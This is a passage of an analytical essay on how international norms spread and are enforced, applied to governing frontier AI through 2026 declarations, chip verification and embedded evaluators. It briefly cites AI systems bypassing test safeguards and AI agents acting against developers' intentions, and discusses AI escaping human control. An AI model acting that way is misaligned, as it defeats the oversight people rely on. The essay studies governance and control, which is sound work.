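Both of those norms succeeded, and every norm that reaches nearly all states must first be adopted by a third of them. Steady imitation would also produce something that looks like a tipping point. Suppose x is the share of states that have adopted a norm, and new adoptions are proportional to x(1 − x), the chance that an adopter and a non-adopter meet. That product is 0.09 when a tenth of states have adopted the norm, 0.22 at a third, and 0.25 at a half, where it peaks. Adoption would be more than twice as fast at a third as at a tenth, even though the model has no threshold at a third.

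Norms that stalled are a better test of whether support from a third of states leads to a global cascade. The UN convention on the rights of migrant workers dates from 1990 and has about 60 parties, as many as supported the landmine ban in May 1997, but hardly any of the rich countries that migrants move to have joined. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has gone well past a third of states. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt its text, and by late 2025 about half of all states had signed or joined it, but no state with nuclear weapons had done either. A global cascade may need the support of at least about a third of states, but that support is weak evidence that a cascade will follow.

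### Critical states

Which states adopt a norm matters as much as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose is compromised without it, so a state that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to the ban. They add that some states are critical because of their moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. The norm against landmines spread even though one critical state, the United States, refused to join the ban.

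The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, so by that definition it has partly missed its purpose. Russia has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine since 2022, and several of its neighbours have since left the treaty. But the ban has done much good, because each country benefits from clearing its own mines whatever other countries do. Farmers in Mozambique, for example, were safer once the country had cleared its known minefields in 2015.

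The nuclear ban can't work this way, because a state without nuclear weapons has none to destroy when it joins. Supporters answer that the treaty is meant to stigmatise the weapons, and it has given some investors a reason to avoid the companies that make them. That may matter eventually, but the nine nuclear-armed states have so far kept their arsenals.

The threshold model can produce the same result. Suppose that states A to H have thresholds of 0 to 7, while I and J are rivals that will each adopt the norm only after the other has. The cascade stops at eight of the ten states. If only I and J have the weapon, 80 per cent adoption has changed nothing, and recruiting more states like A to H would not help. I and J would have to negotiate with each other to adopt the norm simultaneously.

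A norm on controlling frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case than to the landmine case. If an AI system escaped human control, the harm would spread beyond the country that built it, so one leading developer that didn't follow the norm could defeat its purpose. The United States and China are clearly critical states, because their companies build the most capable models. The Netherlands may be another, because its company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

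### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most direct attempt at such a norm on 21 September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and cites recent cases of AI systems bypassing test safeguards and getting into real-world systems.

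The signers want companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

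An AFP story in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), described this as a call for "binding safety measures". That fairly describes what the leaders want from companies, but the text itself doesn't bind anyone. Most of the companies it addresses are in countries that didn't sign it. A government could satisfy the third request by holding a meeting, which makes that request close to a rule that nobody could violate, by Jurkovich's test.

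Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing twenty countries and the European Commission. They included the Dutch prime minister and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. By 25 September there were 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language report whose headline also mentions the absence of the United States and China.

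Twenty-six states are 13 per cent of the UN's members. A third would be 65, so the call would need 39 more. It could reach that number, since most governments have no frontier developers to restrain and could sign without giving up much. For the same reason, their signatures are poor evidence that the norm is taking hold in the states that do have frontier developers.

Many of these governments also want something in return. None of the twenty countries at the launch was in Latin America or the Caribbean. On 23 November, participants at a summit on AI safety in Barbados urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, presumably this one. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The Call for Control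 includes a promise not to widen the gap in access to AI. Offering computing power might well attract more signers than further warnings would.

Such an offer wouldn't move Washington. The day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. According to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), he added that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in". When Clinton refused to sign the landmine treaty, he offered Korea as an excuse and agreed that the mines should go. Trump offered no excuse, which suggests that he didn't expect blame from anyone who mattered to him. But China Daily also paraphrases him as saying that America meant to keep its lead "safely and responsibly", so he rejected international control without rejecting safety as a standard.

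China's position is less clear. It endorsed human control in its own 2023 initiative, so its absence from the Call for Control looks more like an objection to the forum or the proposed institution than to the principle. If so, China might accept similar wording in a text it helped write.

### The Paris Call and the Secretary-General's framework

The Paris Call followed seven weeks later and cites the Call for Control as part of its groundwork. Five of its six government signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had backed the earlier text at its launch, and only France had not. The ten companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, were a more important addition, because American developers are critical to this norm even when their government is absent. The US Treasury secretary joined the discussion, but neither his government nor China, Google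 or Meta signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

The Paris signers also promise more than the Call for Control asked of its signers. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), they agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository. They also commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. An outsider could check whether a company had published its results. But the repository has no due date, and the promise to comply with national standards requires little of a company whose government sets no strict ones.

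The wording isn't quite settled. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas where the signers want urgent results, but the Canadian version has the same sentence without that word. The difference may be only an editing slip, but rivals would care about verification more than any other part of the promise.

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In Barbados he asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, under independent and credible oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating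 and verifying risks.

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Guterres's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| Governments | 20 at launch, 26 by 25 September | 6 | A request to all 193 UN members |
| Companies | No signers | 10 | No signers |
| Main promise or request | Testing, shared incident reports, a possible institution | Common evaluations and published results | Common baselines and independent oversight |
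| Deadline | None | None | One year |

Guterres is the only one of the three to set a date, but he can't oblige any government to meet it. In the speech reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons but only a "framework" on AI risk. The looser term makes it easier for reluctant governments to take part, but also to finish with just another declaration.

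### Whether declarations prepare binding rules or replace them

Lawyers call non-binding texts like these soft law, and some critics think AI already has too much of it. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that each new declaration counts for less if nobody gains power to enforce it, just as each banknote buys less if a central bank prints more money while the economy produces no more goods. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, and similar statements followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Floridi thinks these statements can do harm, because people who believe that someone is protecting them put less pressure on governments to pass laws.

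A common defense of soft law is that it prepares the way for binding rules, and Floridi accepts that it sometimes does. Decades of non-binding principles on data protection preceded the European Union's data protection law, and voluntary ethics guidelines influenced its AI Act. Floridi discloses that he led one of the groups behind those guidelines and belonged to another. In an older example, the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a statement of principle in 1948, then two binding human rights covenants in 1966.

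Floridi offers four signs that a declaration is a step towards law:

- it has an expiry date or a review
- it describes itself as preparation for a binding instrument, with a timetable
- it gives particular duties to identifiable actors
- it requires some monitoring or reporting

He thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for law, and that even one with all four may fail if governments lose interest. On this basis, he judges most of the big AI declarations to be substitutes.

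The Call for Control does slightly better. It divides its requests among companies, governments and UN members, although these are broad groups, and it looks ahead to an institution that could set standards. But it has no review, no timetable and no requirement to report on what the signers have done. The Paris Call has named companies and a promise to publish results, so it at least partly shows the last two signs. Neither text commits anyone to negotiate a binding instrument.

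Finnemore and Sikkink give some support to both sides. They say that in most cases a norm has to enter specific international rules or organisations before it can reach a tipping point, because those rules clarify what counts as a violation and how states will respond. That supports Floridi's demand for something firmer. But women's suffrage spread without such rules, and the UN convention on women's political rights came only in 1952, after most of that spread had happened. Parliaments gave women the vote by changing the law in public, so nobody needed an inspector to check whether they had complied. Governments can't see inside an AI laboratory in the same way, so a norm on controlling frontier models probably needs rules and an overseer much earlier.

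Floridi says his argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. Three years after Bletchley, it is too early to tell, since the human rights covenants came eighteen years after the Universal Declaration. Floridi replies that AI changes within months, and that the most powerful actors benefit from keeping its governance fragmented. If governments have a draft by Guterres's deadline of November 2027 that assigns duties and creates an overseer, the declarations of 2026 will look like preparation for it, especially if the United States and China helped write it.

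## How breaches are detected and what they cost

If governments agree on limits for frontier AI, each will want to know whether the others comply. Breaches are usually easier to detect when a rule forbids using something than when it forbids developing it. An army that fires nerve gas leaves victims and contaminated soil. But after joining the 1972 convention against biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them in a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

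A company may have been using a new AI model for months before the public hears about it at release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checks on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### What else inspectors would see

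Arms control is rare, even though it would save both sides money and the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a government that wants to prove it isn't cheating can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the problem is what else the inspectors would learn, since someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also finds out how to attack it.

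Inspections under a deal must therefore reveal enough that a cheat would probably get caught, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. Suppose inspectors need to see at least half of a country's bases to deter cheating, but seeing more than a third would let their government plan a successful attack. No level of inspection then meets both requirements, even if both countries would rather avoid an arms race.

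Coe and Vaynman test this on three cases that make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. In one, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive UN inspections after the Gulf War of 1991, although it turned out to have no banned weapons left. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow him. He had some reason to, since American officials admitted in 1999 that spies had worked on the inspection teams. But the obstruction left other governments unsure whether his weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

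Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

Other scholars put more blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because the other side refuses inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. That is a little too simple, because some hawks would oppose any treaty with an enemy. Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role in her later book. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), she argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

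AI looks like a hard case. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the prospects for an agreement depend on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy. The same chips can train a medical model or a system for breaking into computer networks. AI laboratories also have another reason to keep inspectors out. A spy who learns a training method or copies a model has already taken much of the advantage, while one who sees a missile base still has to build the missiles.

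### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Governments have the most experience of checking on each other in nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they do it. Countries without nuclear weapons report all their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure it and keep the declared sites under surveillance. To find secret sites, the inspectors rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. A separate network of 300 stations monitors for nuclear tests, including by sampling the air for particles from them.

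The strictest versions of these systems have no known major failures, and they detected the few serious violations on record. That is encouraging, although other violations may still be secret. Under earlier versions, inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen them greatly.

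Baker concludes that checking large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as checking nuclear programmes, but only after much preparation. Researchers would have to find affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them. Governments would also need to start with a limited system that they could expand quickly. The strictest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers tried them on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range ones. The superpowers also told each other where their nuclear bases were, so disclosing the locations of data centres should be a reasonable request.

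This optimism covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips. Fujimoto and Benz are less hopeful about checking what an AI system might do. They describe how inspectors told the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads, and experts on both sides could check the result. No comparable measurement can establish that an AI system won't cause harm. The objection is sound, but it applies much more to a rule about dangerous capabilities than to one about how many chips a company may use.

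Good methods also need willing governments. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Checking chips and data centres

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to check because large training runs need a lot of equipment. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 90 days contain about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds. A training run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 90 days therefore needs

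10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

These chips and their cooling would draw around 45 megawatts. Epoch AI already tracks the largest data centres using satellite images and building permits, but a photograph can't show what the chips are doing. If better software cut the computation required by a factor of ten, a developer would need only about 3,200 chips, which would be far easier to hide.

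The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, was meant to catch smuggling by requiring exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. A trusted server could send a chip a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This wouldn't reveal what the chip was being used for or cover older chips that lack the feature.

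Also in 2025, Baker and four co-authors published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent ways of checking how companies develop and use AI. One relies on security features inside the chips and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. Baker and colleagues argue that a cheat who defeats one method would still have to get past the others, but they caution that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested, and that governments could abuse it.

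The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, went much further in a draft treaty that November. The treaty would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, which might eventually allow a small hidden cluster to develop superintelligence. The plan is consistent, but it would require far more intrusion than any government has yet accepted for AI.

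None of these methods would easily verify compliance with a limit on recursive self-improvement. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, so from the outside the training may look like serving customers. Many research experiments also use few chips. To find out how much of a company's research its AI is doing, someone would have to look at internal records and talk to the staff.

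### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have started doing this at two American companies, by invitation. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let them work inside the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but has also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

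In October six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began working at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company can't block their reports, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reasons that publishing some safety evidence would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can study the evidence privately and publish their conclusions. This is a way around the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, because the public gets some assurance without seeing the secrets.

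METR's first major report since then shows how well this works. Between August and October, a small METR team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that the team interviewed about 15 employees and did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

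METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies made no important redactions in that assessment beyond those the report pointed out. The different subjects of the two assessments probably explain the contrast. Evidence about how fast a company is improving its models overlaps with evidence about how it does so, which rivals want most.

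Unless a reviewer has the right to disclose redactions, readers can't tell a well-supported conclusion from a censored one. METR has also used its right to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

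OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and they differ from METR's in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
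|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks |
| Publication | No company veto | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| What the evaluators may disclose | Whether redactions affected important findings | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

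Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. But the ban on publishing results about internal models keeps the public from learning about the stage of development that is hardest to see. Apollo Research has a longer pilot, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may publicly explain the limits of its work.

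Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. So people noticed the shortfall within days, but OpenAI has so far faced few consequences beyond some criticism.

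These pilots are evidence that outsiders can work inside a frontier laboratory and publish unwelcome findings, but they would do less to reassure a rival government. An official in Beijing would have to trust an American nonprofit's conclusions about an American company without seeing most of the evidence, and the company could end the arrangement.

### How large a penalty has to be

Detection deters a violator only if something unpleasant follows. In the simplest model, an actor keeps a rule when

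p × L > G,

where p is the chance that others detect a breach and punish it, L is what the penalty costs the violator, and G is the gain from the breach. If secretly breaking a limit would earn a company $20 billion and it has a 25 per cent chance of getting caught and punished, the penalty must exceed $80 billion. Raising that chance to 50 per cent would halve the penalty required. If governments punish only half the breaches they detect, however, p falls back to 25 per cent, which is why a good inspection system can't make up for reluctant enforcement.

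Coe and Vaynman derive a fuller version for a deal that relies on spies and satellites without inspectors. In slightly simplified notation, one side can agree not to arm in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the total the deal saves the two sides, W − V is how much better off the violator is if it succeeds than if it gets caught, and k is the cost of trying. As before, δ is the weight on the next period.

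The left side is the expected penalty, which can't exceed S because the other party can only take away benefits the deal created. Suppose δ is close to 1, λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. If success is worth 30, the deal holds once τ reaches about 11 per cent. If success is worth 100, τ has to reach about 89 per cent, and at 120 even certain detection isn't enough. A norm against building a decisive technology would therefore need a penalty beyond the loss of the agreement's benefits.

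### Blame and praise

Reciprocity means that when one party breaks a norm, others stop complying too. It works best when retaliation hurts mainly the violator, as when one country raises tariffs and its trading partner does the same. It doesn't suit a norm against torture, because a government can't sensibly respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens.

Public shaming is easier to impose, but its record is mixed. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton compared 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. Governments criticised by the UN, campaigners or the news media often improved political rights afterwards, for instance by holding elections, but they seldom reduced killings and torture. Some increased them. One difficulty is that critics concentrate on the worst offenders, who may be the least likely to change. But in a 2012 study, Matthew Krain found that shaming reduced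 the severity of genocides and political mass killings.

The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied the UN's regular human rights reviews, in which governments make recommendations to each other. Governments go easier on their friends, but they accept criticism from a friend more often than the same criticism from a state with weaker ties. A British complaint about an American AI company may therefore do more good than a Chinese one, although Britain would be more reluctant to make it.

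Praise may matter more than shaming when a norm is just starting. In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) argues that the early cascades of government support for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions came more from governments' wish to be seen as leaders, and from campaigners who praised them, than from imitation or the shaming of laggards. She also argues that opposition from great powers helped. Her account qualifies Finnemore and Sikkink's emphasis on peer pressure.

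Something similar may have happened between Anthropic and OpenAI, since Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's. But actors earn praise for joining, whether or not they later comply, and praise gives little protection against an actor that doesn't want to be admired for restraint.

### Exclusion, sanctions and force

The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued in *Outcasting* (2011) that international law often works by denying violators the benefits of cooperation, which they call *outcasting*. They compare it to medieval Iceland, which had no police but could put an offender outside the protection of the law. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that joined had to stop trading ozone-depleting chemicals with those that stayed out. This gave countries that wanted to keep their customers a reason to join without anyone using force.

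For outcasting to work on AI, the members of an agreement need something valuable to withhold from a violator, such as chips, cloud computing or access to their markets. This gives the United States and its allies a good deal of leverage over most countries. They have less over China, because American export controls have restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022, and they can't threaten to withhold chips they already refuse to sell. Relaxing those controls in return for compliance might accomplish more, since it would give China something to lose.

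Researchers disagree about how often broader economic sanctions work. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues examined 204 episodes and judged about a third at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had earlier reviewed the 40 successes in a previous edition and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, force had decided the outcome or the target had never made the demanded concession. Both counts probably understate the value of threats, since a government that gives in to the threat of sanctions never comes under them.

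Force is the harshest and most dangerous penalty. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. This might deter a government that expected others to find its project in time. But a state that mistook an ordinary data centre for such a bid could start a war by sabotaging it.

### Whether most breaches are deliberate

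In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram and Antonia Chayes, a lawyer and a former American defence official, argued that the focus on penalties was misplaced because governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. When they fail to, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or skill to comply, or changes take time. They recommended clarifying the rule and helping the state meet it, since sanctions are costly and governments rarely impose them.

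In their 1996 reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance is generally high, but argued that this is because most treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway. If a government that planned to build five missiles promises to build no more than six, its compliance is no evidence that the treaty works. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty brings larger benefits, but it also increases the temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement.

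Statistics on monetary policy give them some support. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein re-examined the question in 2005 and found that much of the apparent effect came from differences that already existed between the countries that chose to accept the rule and those that didn't.

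The Montreal Protocol shows that financial help and trade restrictions can work together. In 1995 Russia warned that it couldn't stop making ozone-depleting chemicals on time. The other parties accepted that this was largely because it lacked the capacity after the Soviet collapse, and rich countries helped pay to close the factories. In the meantime, the parties also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russian production ended in 2000.

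AI norms will probably be breached both through ambiguity and through cheating. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same evidence and disagreed about whether some models had crossed a warning threshold, which looks more like the ambiguity the Chayeses describe than like cheating. The Paris Call's promise to follow national standards is so shallow that its signers could keep it almost perfectly, but a limit that forced a leading company to stop training would be deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, and would need the kind of enforcement they say deep agreements require.

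### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013, the Syrian government killed at least 734 people with nerve gas in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, according to Orchard and Wiener (2023) in *Norms and Norm Contestation*. Neither ambiguity nor incapacity can explain the attack. A year earlier, President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" that would change his thinking about military action. After the attack, his government announced with high confidence that Syria was responsible, and he decided on air strikes.

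Punishing Syria was much harder than identifying it as the culprit. Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support military action, though he wasn't constitutionally required to, and lost the vote. Obama then struggled to win authorisation from Congress. The crisis ended when the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons, a deal the UN Security Council endorsed in Resolution 2118. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

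The threat of force had therefore achieved more than a few air strikes probably would have, but it didn't end the attacks. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, later counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the war. It attributed almost all of them to the government and dated about 90 per cent to after Ghouta. Many involved chlorine, which has so many ordinary uses that no agreement could have removed it from the country.

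In April 2017 another nerve gas attack killed at least 80 civilians in Khan Shaykhun. President Trump fired missiles at a single air base, and Orchard and Wiener report that chemical attacks did not decline afterwards. A year later an attack on Douma killed at least 40 people, and the United States, Britain and France responded with larger strikes. This time chemical attacks paused. In September 2019 the United States accused Syria of having used chlorine again in May.

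The strikes of 2018 may have deterred the government for a year, as Orchard and Wiener cautiously suggest. But the rebels in Douma surrendered within about a day of the gas attack, and by that summer the government had retaken most of the besieged areas where it had been using gas, so it may have had less reason to keep using it. In the deterrence condition, p was high for a large attack, because journalists and governments were watching closely, but L was small compared with winning the war. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, believed that strikes could restore deterrence without drawing America further into Syria, but a government fighting for its survival could bear a penalty that demanded so little of the punisher.

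Orchard and Wiener point out that Obama and Trump could have relied on the responsibility to protect, a norm under which the Security Council may act when a state fails to protect its people from atrocities. Both presidents chose to defend the ban on chemical weapons instead. That choice made the punishable offence clear, but it also meant that the Syrian government faced no comparable penalty for bombing and shelling, which killed far more Syrians than chemical weapons did.

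Other governments disagreed about the strikes more than about the norm against chemical weapons. Russia called the strikes aggression. Bolivia called the 2017 strike a serious violation of international law but condemned chemical attacks in the same debate. When Russia asked the Security Council to condemn the 2018 strikes, only Bolivia and China voted with it. Syria denied the chemical attacks and did not claim a right to use gas.

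The outcasting of Syria came later. Russia blocked the renewal of a UN investigation in 2017, so in 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gave its staff the power to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. After those investigators blamed the Syrian air force, the members voted 87 to 15 in April 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. It was the organisation's first such suspension, but a light penalty for a government already under heavy sanctions.

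President Assad fell in December 2024, for reasons that had little to do with chemical weapons. The new government invited inspectors back, and the inspectors estimated that more than a hundred sites might have been part of the weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared.

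## Whether norms hold when breaking them would pay

The Syrian government kept using chemical weapons because they helped it survive. Sceptics about norms would expect any government in that position to do the same. They would also say that many governments have never used such weapons because hardly any of them had much to gain.

### The sceptical case

*The Limits of International Law* (2005), by the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, makes the most careful version of this argument. They argue that states pursue their own interests, and that apparent obedience to a rule has one of four causes. Each state may have wanted to act that way anyway. States may need some convention, and this one is as good as any. They may hold back because they fear retaliation, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Or a strong state may be forcing a weak one to comply. Goldsmith and Posner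 leave out any wish to obey international law for its own sake, because they think they can explain how states have behaved without it.

Goldsmith and Posner had already applied this argument to a rule about fishing boats. The American navy captured two fishing boats while blockading Cuba in 1898, and the Supreme Court later ruled that long-standing custom protected such boats. Goldsmith and Posner reviewed the history and found that navies had mostly left fishing boats alone when seizing them wasn't worth the trouble, and had seized them when it was, for instance when the enemy could use the fishermen to crew its warships.

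Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, go further. John Mearsheimer argued in 1994 that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. Stephen Krasner calls rulers' treatment of sovereignty norms "organized hypocrisy" because they keep praising the norms while breaking them whenever doing so benefits them. If these writers are right, years of compliance with an AI norm would be evidence only that nobody had yet had a good reason to break it.

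Evidence against this view is hard to find because a sceptic can always say that a government complied to protect its reputation. But breaking a rule damages a reputation only if other people care about the rule. A government that complies because it fears blame is still responding to a norm, even if it doesn't believe in it, which is all that Bicchieri's account requires. The sceptic therefore has to argue that blame is too weak to outweigh any serious gain. The best evidence against that claim would be a case in which decision-makers saw a real advantage in breaking a norm, had little reason to fear retaliation, and kept to it anyway. Private records of their reasons would be better evidence than speeches.

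### Three prohibitions in the Second World War

Total war is a good test of whether norms hold, since every government involved had a great deal to gain from winning. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared prohibitions on chemical weapons, the bombing of civilians, and submarine attacks on merchant ships, all from the years between the world wars, in his book *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) and an article, *Which Norms Matter?* (1997).

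Legro wanted to rate the strength of each norm before looking at whether anyone obeyed it, which avoids the circular reasoning that Finnemore and Sikkink warn about. He used three measures:

- *specificity*: how clearly the rule defines what it allows and forbids
- *durability*: how long the rule has been in force, and how well it has survived violations
- *concordance*: how widely governments accept the rule in treaties and diplomacy

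If a norm's own strength determines whether states obey it, the strongest prohibition should hold best. The submarine rule scored highest. A 1936 protocol, which Germany and Britain both accepted, barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first getting the people on board to safety. The ban on gas was also simple, but the United States and Japan had not ratified it, and Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 without suffering much for it. The norm against bombing civilians was the weakest, because governments had never adopted the detailed rules that a group of lawyers drafted in 1923.

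| Prohibition | Strength before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Highest | Germany broke it within months, Britain in 1940 and the United States on its first day in the war |
| Chemical weapons | Middle | Germany and the Western Allies never used them against each other in battle |
| Bombing civilians | Lowest | Britain and Germany mostly spared each other's cities until mid-1940, then bombed them heavily |

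The strongest norm collapsed first. Legro found a better explanation in organisational culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about what kind of war it should fight. These beliefs influence what the service buys, plans and practises. When war comes, it is therefore ready and willing to take some forbidden actions, while others would require its officers to improvise something they dislike.

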